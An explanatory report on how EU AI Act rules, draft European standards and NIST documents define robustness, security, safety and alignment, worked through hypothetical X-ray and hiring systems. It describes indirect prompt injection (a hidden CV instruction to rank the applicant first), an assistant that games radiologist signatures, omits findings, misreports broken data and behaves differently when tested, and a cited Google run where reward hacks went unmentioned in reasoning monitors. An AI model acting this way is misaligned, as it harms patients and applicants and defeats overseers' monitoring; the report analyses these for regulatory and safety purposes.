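For software that uses a language model to rank job applicants, a relevant test for paragraph 4 would use CVs with spelling mistakes, unusual layouts, foreign qualifications and text that a scanner has garbled. It would also check what happens when the model's supplier releases an update or has an outage. For paragraph 5, an obvious attack is a CV with white text on a white background that instructs the model to rank the applicant first. The cybersecurity draft would call this *indirect prompt injection*, because the instructions arrive inside a document that the system processes. COMPL-AI's exam questions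 and generic attacks show only whether the underlying model is prone to similar mistakes.

The rest of the system can also make the result better or worse. A filter that removes invisible text might block the attack even if the model is vulnerable to it, and code that cuts every CV off after two pages might ruin the ranking an excellent model produces. COMPL-AI doesn't detect either effect, and its robustness tests don't cover backup plans, feedback loops or poisoned training data.

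The scores can still help a company choosing between two language models to rule out one that follows almost any instruction hidden in its input. Everyone runs the same tests, so a developer can't pick only the ones its model passes, as it could under standards that leave the choice to the provider. The drawback is that every model is tested on the same exam questions and film reviews, whatever the product is for. The scores are best used as evidence about one component, alongside tests of the finished system for its intended purpose.

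### Assurance cases

An *assurance case* instead starts with a claim about a particular system and breaks it into smaller claims until each one is narrow enough to support with evidence. Engineers have long used this method for railways and nuclear plants.

In the work on language models described earlier, Bueno Momcilovic and colleagues combined assurance cases with a structured vocabulary of attacks, defences and legal duties, and with factsheets that record the evidence. A companion paper from 2024, *Developing Assurance Cases for Adversarial Robustness and Regulatory Compliance in LLMs*, has two worked examples, one for natural language and one for computer code. The defences sit at several stages, so the argument doesn't depend on the model resisting every attack by itself. A further layer deals with changing risks, because a new jailbreak may undermine an argument that was previously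 sound.

For the X-ray software, the top claim might be that it remains acceptably robust in the hospitals named in its instructions. The case could look like this:

| Smaller claim | Possible evidence |
|---|---|
| It finds nearly as many pneumonias on each listed scanner | Separate test results for every scanner |
| It recognises images that it can't handle | Tests with overexposed, cropped and rotated images |
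| Patients still get a diagnosis when the software stops | A rehearsal in which radiologists take over |
| A server failure doesn't lose any results | A planned shutdown during a test |
| Performance doesn't decline unnoticed | Monthly comparisons with confirmed diagnoses |

The company's original test, on one new scanner, supports part of the first row. This layout makes the missing evidence obvious, unlike a score of 0.89. Attacks would need a separate branch, with evidence for paragraph 5.

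An assurance case has no built-in pass mark, however, and a well-written argument can rest on poor evidence. The company still chooses the claims, and if it leaves out portable scanners, the case may look complete to anyone who doesn't know that hospitals use them. So reviewers have to look for missing claims as well as check the listed ones, which requires knowledge of both radiology and machine learning. Two companies' cases are also much harder to compare than two scores.

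The European cybersecurity draft is closer to this method than to COMPL-AI. Its clauses start with the circumstances of use, move through vulnerabilities, threats and risks to measures, tests and documentation, and require links between these steps. If the robustness standard has the same structure, a provider could still include a benchmark score in its file, but only as evidence for one claim about one component.

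## The NIST documents: robustness as generalisation, attacks as a security matter

A US hospital that buys the X-ray software is more likely to ask about NIST's AI Risk Management Framework than about Article 15. Like the Act, the framework treats attacks as a security matter and excludes them from its definition of robustness. But it separates other concepts differently from the Act, and NIST's own specialists on attacks use "robustness" to mean the ability to withstand attacks, which the framework puts under security.

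### The definitions

The framework lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, and three of them contain the terms that matter here. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), the relevant chapter, defines them roughly as follows:

| Term | Heading | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Valid and reliable | Results are close to the true values, or to values that people accept as true |
| Reliability | Valid and reliable | The system performs as required, without failure, for a given time under given conditions |
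| Robustness "or generalizability" | Valid and reliable | The system maintains its level of performance "under a variety of circumstances" |
| Safe | Safe | Under defined conditions, the system doesn't endanger human life, health, property or the environment |
| Resilient | Secure and resilient | The system withstands unexpected adverse events or changes, or degrades gracefully when it has to |
| Secure | Secure and resilient | The system keeps its confidentiality, integrity and availability by preventing unauthorised access and use |

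Most of this comes from ISO/IEC TS 5723, an international vocabulary of trustworthiness terms from 2022. NIST quotes its definitions of accuracy, reliability, robustness and safety, and adapts its definition of resilience. The robustness definition refers to "a variety of circumstances", which is less demanding than ISO/IEC's series on neural networks, which refers to *any* circumstances. A company can test a variety of circumstances once they have been chosen, but the framework leaves that choice to the company.

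The alternative name, "generalizability", suggests that NIST mainly means distributional robustness. The X-ray software is reliable if it finds 92 percent of pneumonias every month for two years on the old scanner, and it is also robust if it finds about the same percentage on a new one.

Accuracy overlaps with robustness. NIST wants accuracy measures to show that results hold beyond the training conditions, and test sets to represent expected use. A test on the new scanner could therefore count towards accuracy if the hospital had planned to buy that scanner, and towards robustness if it had not.

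Adversarial examples and data poisoning appear under "secure and resilient", as common security concerns, alongside the theft of models and training data.

NIST's definition of safety applies only under "defined conditions", so someone has to specify those conditions before anyone can judge whether the X-ray software is safe. NIST covers unfair treatment under a separate heading, so hiring software that rejects good applicants because of their accents could be safe in NIST's sense and still be unfair.

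### Uses that nobody anticipated

NIST considerably changes the ISO definition of robustness by adding two sentences. The first extends robustness to uses "not initially anticipated". Under the second, the system should minimise potential harm to people when it operates in an unexpected setting.

Suppose the company developed its software for adults, and a doctor uses it to read a four-year-old's X-ray. Article 15 barely applies to this use, because the Act judges performance against the intended purpose. If the use was reasonably foreseeable, the company would have to consider it in its Article 9 risk assessment. Recital 75 also mentions unexpected situations, but neither Article 9 nor the recital requires the software to work on children. Under NIST's definition, how the software handles the child's X-ray is part of its robustness, whether or not anyone foresaw the use.

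NIST also asks for more than stable accuracy. Read literally, the added text requires a system in an unexpected setting to perform exactly as it does in expected uses and also to minimise harm. Software can't always do both. If a system can't read children's X-rays, for example, the least harmful response is to give no result and send the image to a radiologist. A sensible reading is that the system should keep performing where it can and otherwise fail harmlessly.

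Unanticipated uses are hard to test for, because any use named in the test plan, such as X-raying children, has already been anticipated. The practical alternative is a general check for images unlike the training data. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's technical report on attacks (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), cites an impossibility result for such checks, which applies when familiar and unfamiliar data overlap. Software trained on adults' X-rays might easily recognise that a four-year-old's is unusual, but a tall fifteen-year-old's could look like an adult's. It seems best to treat harmless failure as a goal, which is the term NIST itself uses for robustness.

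### From the 2021 draft to the framework

NIST's *Taxonomy of AI Risk* (2021), a preparatory draft for the framework, compares the qualities of an AI model to kinds of validity in the social sciences. Robustness corresponds to *external validity*, which is whether a finding holds outside the study that produced it. A model is robust if it generalises to settings beyond those of its training, and a suitable measure is its error on new datasets.

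The 2021 draft advises against using models "off label", on data unlike their training data. Under that advice, the software should not be used on the four-year-old. By 2023, NIST also wanted the software to limit the harm if somebody used it on her anyway.

The meaning of reliability changed more. In the draft, a model is reliable if it is free from measurement bias and its output is insensitive to small changes in the input. A robustness certificate proves something close to the second condition, so in 2021 the X-ray company could have presented its certificate as evidence of reliability. In the framework, reliability means working without failure over time, and the certificate now fits better under security.

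The draft also separates technical attributes, which a mostly automated test can measure, from socio-technical ones, which need human judgement. Accuracy and robustness are technical, while safety is socio-technical. The draft gives the example of innovative medical devices, for which the US Food and Drug Administration convenes panels of experts who set safety standards, considering the state of the field and what society expects. On this view, even an excellent robustness score can't establish that the X-ray software is safe, because somebody still has to decide how much safety is enough. The framework dropped this division and calls all the characteristics socio-technical, but it still leaves the choice of metrics and thresholds to human judgement.

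### Where robustness ends and resilience begins

NIST says that resilience "relates to robustness", but tries to distinguish the two by adding that resilience goes beyond the provenance of the data to include unexpected or adversarial use. This seems to mean that robustness depends on where the inputs come from, and resilience on what people do with the system. X-rays from a new scanner would then test the software's robustness, and doctored X-rays from a claimant would test its resilience.

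This distinction works for those two cases, but the definitions don't follow it consistently. Robustness includes unanticipated uses, and resilience includes unexpected changes in the environment, so the four-year-old and the new scanner both fit either term. NIST also states that security includes resilience. Taken literally, that would make coping with a new scanner part of security, which is surely not what NIST meant.

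Resilience also has two definitions, a few lines apart. In one, a resilient system withstands adverse events or degrades gracefully, and in the other it returns to normal function afterwards. If ransomware stops the X-ray server for four hours and the hospital restores it from a backup, the software has returned to normal but hasn't withstood the attack. A company that claims resilience should specify which definition it tested against.

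### NIST's report on attacks

Vassilev and colleagues write that they adopt the framework's concepts of security, resilience and robustness. But they call the ability to withstand security and privacy attacks "a property often known as robustness" and cite the framework for this, although the framework puts that ability under "secure and resilient". Later they equate accuracy with average-case performance and robustness with worst-case performance, as machine learning researchers do. Their eight-page glossary has no entry for robustness. They exclude failures that involve no attacker, such as plain inaccuracy, from their scope.

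The new scanner is therefore a typical robustness problem in the framework, but the report doesn't cover it. The doctored image is a typical robustness problem in the report and a security problem in the framework. A supplier that advertises its product as "robust according to NIST" needs to say which NIST document it means.

The report classifies attacks by the attacker's goal:

- *Availability* attacks stop other people from getting timely and reliable service. An attacker might poison the training data until the X-ray software is useless, or send inputs that take very long to process.
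- *Integrity* attacks make the system produce the output the attacker wants, for instance by altering an X-ray so that the software misses a pneumonia.
- *Privacy* attacks extract information about the training data or the model.
- *Misuse* attacks, which apply only to generative AI, get around the restrictions that the owner has placed on a system. Jailbreaks belong here.

Vassilev and colleagues define a direct prompting attack as one carried out by the system's primary user. This avoids one of the difficulties in Article 15, which is whether a user can be an "unauthorised third party".

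They also classify attacks by what the attacker knows and controls, which matters for the X-ray company's plan to limit the number of submissions. Recent black-box attacks on classifiers typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, so a limit of ten images per account should make them much harder, while a limit of 10,000 would do little to stop them. But an attacker can also prepare the image on a substitute model and submit only the result, because adversarial examples can transfer from one model to another.

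Some real attacks are much cruder than the ones researchers study. Vassilev and colleagues describe a commercial detector of phishing webpages that marked 4,600 samples as uncertain. Researchers found 100 adversarial examples among them, which attackers had made with simple methods such as cropping, masking and blurring. In the second half of 2020, the face recognition service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its identity checks. Some of these people wore masks or used pictures of somebody else. Blurring and cropping are also standard in tests of accidental image corruption. The X-ray company could sensibly include them in its security tests too, since a fraudster may find it easier to blur an image than to calculate a perturbation.

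### What the defences can't promise

According to Vassilev and colleagues, the widely used machine learning algorithms have no security proofs, and developers adopt most defences because they appear to work. Many of these defences later fail. Researchers bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples in one study and thirteen defences in another. Detecting an adversarial example is, in theory, as hard as classifying it correctly, so the X-ray company can't solve the problem by adding a detector in front of a fragile model.

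The report cites a result showing that if a language model has any probability of an undesired behaviour, some prompt exists that triggers it. Training that makes the behaviour rarer without removing it therefore leaves the model open to attack. The result doesn't establish how long it would take to find the prompt. Vassilev and colleagues still recommend testing before release, since it can make a successful attack require more effort than most attackers will make. But they suggest that organisations consider further measures when a model has potentially harmful capabilities or people rely on it in high-stakes settings.

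In June 2026, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof that extends Kurt Gödel's logic to AI, and presented it as support for continuously monitoring and updating the security of AI systems. For the X-ray company, this would mean following the attack test before certification with many more.

Defences are also hard to compare, because papers use different assumptions and methods. The report recommends measuring several qualities together and discarding any option if another is better on at least one quality and no worse on the rest. Versions A and B of the classifier pass this check, but version C, which flags every patient, fails because version B does better in all four tests.

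A draft successor to the report, also titled *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin and four co-authors, 2026), is open for comment until 18 December 2026. Its abstract is almost identical to the earlier one, except that it refers to "SI systems", short for Super Intelligence, instead of AI systems. According to a NIST bulletin (2026), the draft focuses on attacks on AI agents, which have their own index.

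### Alignment, and the profiles for particular uses

Alignment is not one of the framework's seven characteristics, and NIST's documents use the word in different senses. NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023) of the framework says responsible practices can help "align the decisions" about AI with intended aims and values, but people make these decisions. Vassilev and colleagues come closer to the researchers' sense when they describe training that aligns a language model with human preferences. They also list "misaligned outputs" among integrity violations, which they define as the result of deliberate interference. Alignment researchers, however, worry about models that go wrong without any attacker.

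A third use of "alignment" is political. In a March presentation, NIST (2026) repeats a White House instruction to evaluate Chinese models for "alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship". A model that repeats those talking points because its developer wanted it to is also aligned with its developer.

Some problems that alignment researchers would recognise appear under other headings. The same presentation puts NIST's research on AI agents that cheat in evaluations under "Securing AI Agent Systems", although the agents cheat to raise their own scores and no attacker is involved. The pneumonia model that relied on hooks at the edges of images would fall under accuracy in the 2021 draft, which warns that current methods can't guarantee that a model has learned a causal relationship.

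NIST also publishes *profiles*, which adapt its frameworks to particular technologies or sectors. The Generative AI Profile (AI 600-1) applies the AI Risk Management Framework to systems that produce text, images and other content. It covers prompt injection and data poisoning under information security, which is consistent with the main framework.

The draft Cyber AI Profile builds on NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. According to Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence*, the profile follows the framework's six functions, from Govern to Recover, and offers references instead of specific instructions. NIST's presentation lists adversarial attacks, "model drift" and inaccurate results among the challenges the profile addresses. Drift usually means that a model performs worse as the data change, which is a problem of distributional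 robustness. The cybersecurity team at a company that follows the profile may therefore check whether the X-ray software still works, and its records would be evidence for paragraph 4 of Article 15 as well as paragraph 5.

### The X-ray failures under both sets of headings

| What goes wrong | EU AI Act | NIST framework |
|---|---|---|
| A worn detector adds grain to the images | Robustness (Article 15, paragraph 4) | Valid and reliable |
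| The hospital replaces its scanner | Robustness, most likely | Valid and reliable |
| An intruder changes labels in the training data | Cybersecurity (Article 15, paragraph 5) | Secure and resilient |
| Someone alters an image to hide a pneumonia | Cybersecurity | Secure and resilient |
| The server crashes | Robustness | Secure and resilient |
| A doctor uses the software on a child | Risk management (Article 9), if foreseeable | Valid and reliable |

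The EU and NIST agree on the first four rows. The server crash is the case most likely to cause a filing mistake, because backups count towards robustness in the EU and towards resilience at NIST. (Frequent crashes would also count against NIST's reliability.) A company that has organised its evidence under NIST's headings should copy its backup tests into the robustness part of its Article 15 file.

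NIST's definitions also don't mention feedback loops, which Article 15(4) covers for systems that keep learning. NIST accepts that its characteristics rarely all apply in every setting, and expects organisations to balance them against each other. Under Article 15, a company can't drop accuracy, robustness or cybersecurity on the grounds that it matters less to customers.

In the second part of the framework, NIST (2023) states that its recommended actions are not a checklist and that organisations may choose among the categories. A company could therefore follow the framework in good faith without ever testing a second scanner, but an EU regulator would need to see the test results.

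NIST's general security guidance has a similar gap. NIST acknowledges, on its *AI Research* page about security and resilience, that existing frameworks can't comprehensively address evasion, membership inference and other attacks on machine learning, so the guidance is incomplete evidence for paragraph 5.

The NIST documents are still useful for preparing an Article 15 file. The framework recommends realistic test sets and mentions separate results for different parts of the data, which would show whether the X-ray software does badly on a particular scanner or patient group. The report on attacks describes them in far more detail than the Act does.

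The 2021 draft contains an official crosswalk to EU terms, but the crosswalk predates the final Act and uses the expert group's 2019 ethics guidelines. It puts the EU's "technical robustness" in the same row as four NIST attributes: accuracy, reliability, robustness, and security and resilience. "Safety" is in a different row. Matching "technical robustness" to all four attributes suits those guidelines, but using that match for Article 15 would merge three duties that the Act keeps separate.

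### The revision of the framework

In its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework. NIST still listed the revised version as upcoming in its March presentation, and describes the revision as in progress on its website.

That instruction does not require new definitions of robustness, safety, security or resilience, since none of the current definitions mentions the three subjects. The definition of safety comes closest because it includes danger to the environment, but that is a much wider idea than climate change, and the definition comes from the ISO vocabulary. The advice to have a diverse team carry out risk management seems more likely to be affected. NIST could still change the definitions for other reasons while revising the text.

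A new profile for critical infrastructure, such as power grids and water systems, may do more to clarify the vocabulary. Sheh and Stanley (2026) set out the plan in April in *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile*, and NIST still described the profile as under development in August. The profile will keep the framework's characteristics, but it is also meant to harmonise and bridge definitions across AI, infrastructure and related fields.

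Sheh and Stanley, whose document is based on the framework, use the researchers' term "adversarial robustness" and stress the need for it at every stage of a system's life. They also want systems to degrade gracefully and fail safely. One of their examples is a plant-monitoring system that is hardened against adversarial input and also monitored for changes outside the conditions in which it has been verified, so each kind of robustness has its own safeguard. They ask readers to send in sources of "confusion, contradiction, and ambiguity". NIST's use of "robustness" in two senses would be one such source.

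## Product safety and alignment compared on one system

Article 9 of the AI Act requires the X-ray company to maintain a risk management system for the product's whole life. As part of that system, the company itself decides how much harm from the software's remaining mistakes is acceptable. An alignment researcher would examine the same product to find out whether its objective is the one its makers intended.

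That question makes more sense for a language model than for a classifier, so suppose the company now adds a language-model assistant. The assistant takes the classifier's score, the patient's notes and any earlier X-rays, and drafts a report for a radiologist to correct and sign.

### How the draft standard defines risk

The European draft standard for Article 9, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (prEN 18228, 2026), went out for comment in May. DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) page gives 11 November as the end of the German comment period, and iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management* page gives March 2027 as the planned publication date.

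The draft describes a chain that leads to harm. A *hazard* is a potential source of harm, such as a classifier that overlooks faint pneumonias. A *risk scenario* is the course of events through which the hazard reaches a particular person. For example, the classifier overlooks a pneumonia, the assistant writes "lungs clear", and a tired radiologist signs the report. The result is a *hazardous situation*, a circumstance that exposes people, property or the environment to the hazard. Here, a patient with pneumonia goes home untreated. *Harm* is the injury that may follow, though the patient may recover or come back the next day.

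*Risk* combines the probability of harm with its severity, as in the Act. artificialintelligenceact.eu (2025) contrasts this with another common definition, the effect of uncertainty on an expected result, which includes results that are better than expected. The draft also leaves out risks to the organisation itself, so the chance of a lawsuit doesn't belong in the X-ray company's file.

The company has to assess risk under the intended purpose and under reasonably foreseeable misuse. The intended purpose includes what the company promises in sales material, so if it advertises overnight reports without a radiologist, that is an intended use. Misuse can be accidental or deliberate, and it can result from human behaviour or from interaction with other AI systems.

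Harm includes damage to health and interference with fundamental rights. According to the draft, interference counts as harm even if it causes no detriment. If the assistant copies one patient's HIV status into another patient's report, that is a harm even if a nurse deletes it five minutes later and nobody suffers. VDE's *Risk Management for High‑risk AI Systems* (2026), from a German engineering association that sells consulting on the subject, describes this broader definition of harm as an extension of ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices. The X-ray company probably has an ISO 14971 file already and could add risks to fundamental rights to it, since Article 9 lets providers combine the two procedures.

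CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence — Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2025) uses an earlier definition of harm from prEN 18228, which counted damage to property or the environment as a harm in its own right. The May version of prEN 18228 counts such damage only when it can injure people or interfere with their rights.

### Who decides what is acceptable

Most of the draft's risk vocabulary comes from ISO/IEC Guide 51, a guide for standards committees on how to write about safety. Guide 51 defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable. The draft is less consistent. One of its notes says that product safety standards understand safety as the absence of unacceptable risk, but that in the draft the word refers to protection from harm. A product that injures one patient in 10,000 might be safe in the first sense, but it has not protected that patient.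 The draft's procedure follows the first sense, because it ends with a judgement on whether the *residual risk*, the risk left after all the safeguards, is acceptable.

The draft defines acceptable risk as the level that people accept in a given context, based on society's current values. It requires the provider to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but doesn't specify any levels. The company therefore has to work out what society accepts and write it down as a number or a rule, ideally before it knows its results.

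Acceptable levels of risk are easier to set for health than for rights. StandICT.eu notes that many methods exist for health and safety risks, but that methods are lacking for the other risks the standard covers. The company can compare its rate of missed pneumonias with the rate in hospitals that don't use the software. There is no similar baseline for how many patients' records an assistant may mix up. The 2025 quality management draft does, however, list factors in severity, including how many people a violation affects, whether anyone can put it right, and whether it affects children.

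### A short risk file for the X-ray system

With invented examples, part of the company's file could look like this:

| Hazard | Risk scenario | Hazardous situation | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier overlooks faint pneumonias | The draft reads "lungs clear" and the radiologist signs it | A patient with pneumonia goes home untreated | Serious illness or death |
| The assistant leaves out minor findings | The report doesn't mention a small shadow on the lung | Nobody arranges a follow-up scan | Late diagnosis of cancer |
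| The assistant mixes up patient records | Another patient's history appears in the report | Staff can read a stranger's medical details | Interference with privacy |
| The classifier finds fewer pneumonias in women | Doctors trust a "clear" result equally for both sexes | More women than men go home untreated | Illness and discrimination |
| Drafts contain errors | A hospital sends them out unsigned at night, against the instructions | An emergency doctor relies on a wrong report | Wrong treatment |

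Next, the company estimates each risk. For the first row, if 500 of every 10,000 patients have pneumonia and the classifier misses 8 percent of them, it misses 40 patients. If a radiologist who has just read "lungs clear" overlooks half of those, 20 go home untreated. If a tenth of these are seriously harmed, the risk is 2 serious harms per 10,000 examinations.

If the company's criterion is at most 1.5, it must reduce the risk. VDE describes a fixed order for this: safer design first, then protective measures, then information and training for users. Article 9(5) of the Act at least puts design first, because its mitigation measures are for risks that the provider can't eliminate through design. VDE's statement that Article 9 contains no such order therefore isn't quite right.

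A better classifier would be the best solution, but suppose the company can't build one in time. As a protective measure, it changes the screen so that radiologists must record their own reading before they see the draft. They now overlook only 30 percent of the classifier's misses. That leaves 12 untreated patients and 1.2 serious harms, which meets the criterion. But if the company had chosen 2.5 as its criterion, the original product would have passed. An assessor should therefore examine the reasons for the criterion at least as closely as the test results.

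The calculation also shows how robustness contributes to safety. The company's test on a new scanner allowed recall to fall by two percentage points. If the classifier misses 10 percent of pneumonias instead of 8, 15 patients go home untreated and 1.5 are seriously harmed, which is exactly the limit. A drop of three points would make the product unsafe by the company's criterion. Researchers can't determine the acceptable drop from a benchmark, because it depends on how often radiologists catch the mistakes and how ill the patients are.

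### The functional safety tradition

Guide 51 covers safety in general. *Functional safety* is a narrower engineering discipline that covers the part of safety that depends on a system responding correctly. For example, a circuit must end an X-ray exposure on time. The discipline's main standard, IEC 61508, grades safety functions by how rarely they fail dangerously. At the strictest level, a function in continuous use must average fewer than one dangerous failure per 100 million hours.

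Testing a language model can't establish a rate like that. One solution is to leave the model unproven and put a simpler safety system around it. ISO/IEC technical report 5469, from 2024, discusses this arrangement, in which conventional safety functions protect people from equipment that AI controls. It also discusses the harder case of using AI inside the safety function. Portail Qualité's July overview listed a further series on the subject, ISO/IEC TS 22440, as still under development.

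In the X-ray product, the simple part could be a program that compares each draft with the classifier's alerts and the radiologist's reading, and blocks any draft that omits a finding from either. An ordinary programmer could write it and test it thoroughly. The program works the same way whether the assistant omitted the finding by mistake or because training had rewarded short reports, so a functional safety engineer does not need to find out which.

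### What an alignment researcher would examine

The AI Act defines an AI system as one that works towards "explicit or implicit objectives", and under Recital 12 these objectives may differ from the system's intended purpose. The company states the intended purpose in its documents, but the objectives depend on how the developer trained the system.

Suppose the developer trained the assistant by rewarding drafts that radiologists signed without changes. This is a sensible approach, because radiologists correct bad reports. But they also sign bad reports that look tidy, and training rewards those just as much. An alignment researcher might run these tests:

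| Question | Test | Worrying result |
|---|---|---|
| Does it pursue the intended goal? | Compare its drafts with its answers when someone asks directly about each finding | It reports a shadow when asked but leaves it out of the draft |
| Does it game its measure of success? | Compare signed drafts with patients' later diagnoses | Radiologists change fewer drafts, but the drafts are no more accurate |
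| Does it report its own failures? | Break the link to last year's X-ray | It writes "no change since last year" |
| Does it behave differently when it believes someone is testing it? | Put the same cases into a labelled test and into ordinary work | It omits fewer findings in the labelled test |

The first test separates alignment from ability. An assistant that can't detect the shadow needs better training in reading images, but that training won't help an assistant that detects the shadow and still leaves it out, because that assistant has learned the wrong aim.

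The last test matters most for the risk file, because every rate in the file comes from testing and the company assumes that the product will perform about as well in ordinary use. If the assistant leaves out 1 percent of findings in tests but 4 percent in ordinary use, the estimates are wrong, and more testing of the same kind won't correct them. This problem doesn't arise for the classifier, which receives only an image and can't tell a test from ordinary use. The first question does apply to the classifier in a simpler form, since a model can be very good at something other than finding pneumonia, as the one that relied on hooks at the edges of images was.

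It isn't clear that the company has to run such tests. The draft standard ties the provider's judgement to the generally acknowledged state of the art, which, according to a note, doesn't necessarily include research still at an experimental stage. Tests for whether a model recognises an evaluation are probably still experimental. But any software tester would think to break a link and read what the assistant writes, and a company would find it hard to justify leaving that test out.

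### Four combinations

Suppose the company has two versions of the assistant. The honest version includes all its findings and marks the uncertain ones. The other has learned to write the reports that radiologists are most likely to sign, and in 10,000 examinations it leaves out 20 pneumonias that the classifier flagged.

Two hospitals buy the product. At the day hospital, radiologists record their own reading first, and the simple program blocks incomplete drafts. The night hospital uses the overnight service described in the brochure, which sends drafts straight to an emergency doctor who relies on them. The figures are again invented, and the limit is still 1.5 serious harms per 10,000 examinations.

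| | Day hospital | Night hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Honest assistant | **Aligned and safe.** 12 patients go home untreated, and 1.2 come to serious harm. | **Aligned but unsafe.** Nobody catches the classifier's 40 misses, and 4 patients come to serious harm. |
| Assistant that maximises signatures | **Misaligned but safe in its present use.** The program blocks all 20 incomplete drafts, so the figure is still 1.2. | **Misaligned and unsafe.** 60 patients go home untreated, and 6 come to serious harm. |

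Alignment doesn't guarantee safety because good aims don't make a system more capable. The honest assistant at the night hospital passes on all the information it has, but that doesn't include flags for the 40 patients the classifier missed. An assistant can also be aligned with a hospital manager who wants shorter reports and still harm patients.

Safety doesn't guarantee alignment either, because a risk file covers particular uses with particular safeguards. NIST's definition of "safe" is likewise limited to defined conditions. At the day hospital, the second assistant has a perfect record. A new manager might notice that the program blocks only 20 drafts in 10,000, conclude that it is hardly needed, and switch it off. The hospital would then lose the safeguard that made the assistant safe, even though the assistant itself hadn't changed.

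The two properties are less separate in most real cases than in the table. In many hospitals, a radiologist checks some drafts carefully and skims the rest. The honest assistant's marks show the radiologist which drafts need attention, which might bring the risk below the limit. The other assistant makes the radiologist's checking less effective.

Misalignment can also make the company's calculation inaccurate. The company multiplied the classifier's misses by the share that radiologists overlook, which it set at 30 percent. A fixed figure is a reasonable approximation for a worn detector, because the detector doesn't learn which mistakes radiologists overlook. An assistant that keeps training on signatures does, because its omissions lead to a signature when radiologists overlook them. The share of its mistakes that they overlook would therefore tend to rise, even if the radiologists are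 as careful as before. Engineers can deal with this by measuring the share again every month, but they need to know that it might change.

### Google's measurement of undisclosed shortcuts

A recent result from Google on *reward hacking* gives an idea of the size of the problem. A model reward hacks when it finds a shortcut that earns a high score without doing the task properly. Many developers watch for this by reading the model's reasoning, the text it writes before its answer.

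Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, that put direct pressure on what the model wrote in its reasoning. According to figures quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26 percent during training, while hacking-related words in its reasoning became 61 percent less frequent. The share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. In a comparable run without that pressure, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the pressure caused the change.

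If there were 100 hacks at the start, 89 would have been mentioned in the reasoning and 11 left out. If the 26 percent rise applies to the number of hacks, there would be 126 at the end, with 80 mentioned and 46 left out, about four times as many unmentioned hacks as before. A developer who only counted suspicious words would have seen a 61 percent fall and probably taken it as an improvement. This was one small run, so the exact figures may not hold for other models, but the mechanism is simple enough that it could easily occur elsewhere.

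Google introduced its safety work on the model in a separate post, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026). The report's "Alignment Assessment" section is in a chapter on loss of control and includes a part on cheating and overreach. "Adversarial Robustness", which concerns jailbreaks, is in a different chapter, on safeguards against misuse. Google therefore treats cheating by a model and the tricking of a model by a user as separate problems.

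### Where a risk file would record it

The contents list of prEN 18228 has no heading for alignment, so the X-ray company would have to decide where a result like Google's belongs. It could list "the assistant takes shortcuts" as a hazard, but a hazard must be able to lead to harm, and a shortcut in a programming exercise has no obvious connection to a patient. To show that such shortcuts could harm patients, the company would need its own evidence, such as drafts that omit findings.

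The finding fits better under the draft's clause on verifying that safeguards work. Suppose the company's file lists a monitor that reads the assistant's reasoning and alerts a radiologist when that reasoning mentions skipping a step. The monitor might catch 89 percent of shortcuts in one version of the assistant and 64 percent in the next, even if the monitor hasn't changed. The company should then lower its estimate of how well the safeguard works and recalculate the residual risk.

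It could only do this if it knew about the change. Google's experiment used a model that isn't in any product, so no product's risk file had to include it. If the X-ray company buys its language model from a supplier, it may never learn how the supplier trained the model's reasoning. The draft has clauses on collecting and reviewing information after a product is on sale, and a careful provider would look for published results like Google's. A sensible purchasing contract would also require the supplier to disclose whether training had put pressure on the reasoning.

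The product's logs wouldn't help much. The companion draft standard on logging, prEN 18229-1, lists events such as changes in input data, accuracy and security status. When the assistant silently leaves out a shadow, the log records that it created a draft report and that a radiologist signed it, as it would for a good report. The standard also provides for events that help to analyse hazardous situations, so the company could log every blocked draft report and every correction by a radiologist, which would reveal a trend but not its cause.

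Leaving the matter out of the file wouldn't protect the company either. The logging draft notes that a system can present a risk that the provider didn't identify before sale. If omitted findings start to hurt patients, the authorities can act even if no one had called it an alignment problem. Rules on reporting serious incidents may also apply then.

The difficulty arises partly because Article 9 is about one system in its intended use, while Google's result is about how a training method changes a model's tendencies, whatever the model is for. The EU addresses such tendencies separately, in its rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk.

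### What should "AI safety" cover?

Researchers also use "AI safety" as the name of a field, and they disagree about what belongs in it. Some would include the company's work on missed pneumonias, while others would reserve the name for problems like hidden reward hacking or for catastrophes that future systems might cause.

In *What Is AI Safety? What Do We Want It to Be?* (2025), Jacqueline Harding and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argue that a project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harms caused by AI systems. They object to describing the field in terms of catastrophic risks from future systems, and to treating it as a branch of safety engineering. Their best argument is that these narrower boundaries are arbitrary, because people should compare projects by how much good they would do. If two projects would each prevent the same amount of suffering, it shouldn't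 matter that one concerns biased hiring software and the other a model that deceives its developers.

Balint Gyevnar and Atoosa Kasirzadeh reach a similar conclusion from the literature. Their systematic review of mostly peer-reviewed research, *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), found a great deal of practical work on current systems, including adversarial robustness and interpretability (the study of how models work internally). They also warn that tying the field to human extinction could put off researchers with other motives and make people who doubt the extinction forecasts resist safety measures. This practical argument is fairly strong, since a hospital engineer doesn't need a view on extinction to install a program that blocks bad reports. Unlike Harding and Kirk-Giannini, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh are comfortable with the link to engineering and see AI safety as a natural extension of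 older work on the safety of technology.

The argument for defining AI safety narrowly is mainly that neglected problems would get more attention. Developers already face pressure from regulators, liability law and paying customers to reduce missed pneumonias. They face much less pressure to fix models that hide their shortcuts, and a budget for "AI safety" in the broad sense could all be spent on missed pneumonias and still match its stated purpose. A broad definition also makes it harder to tell what an organisation does. The reply is that a funder can name the neglected problem directly, for instance "research on deceptive models", without limiting the word "safety" to that problem.

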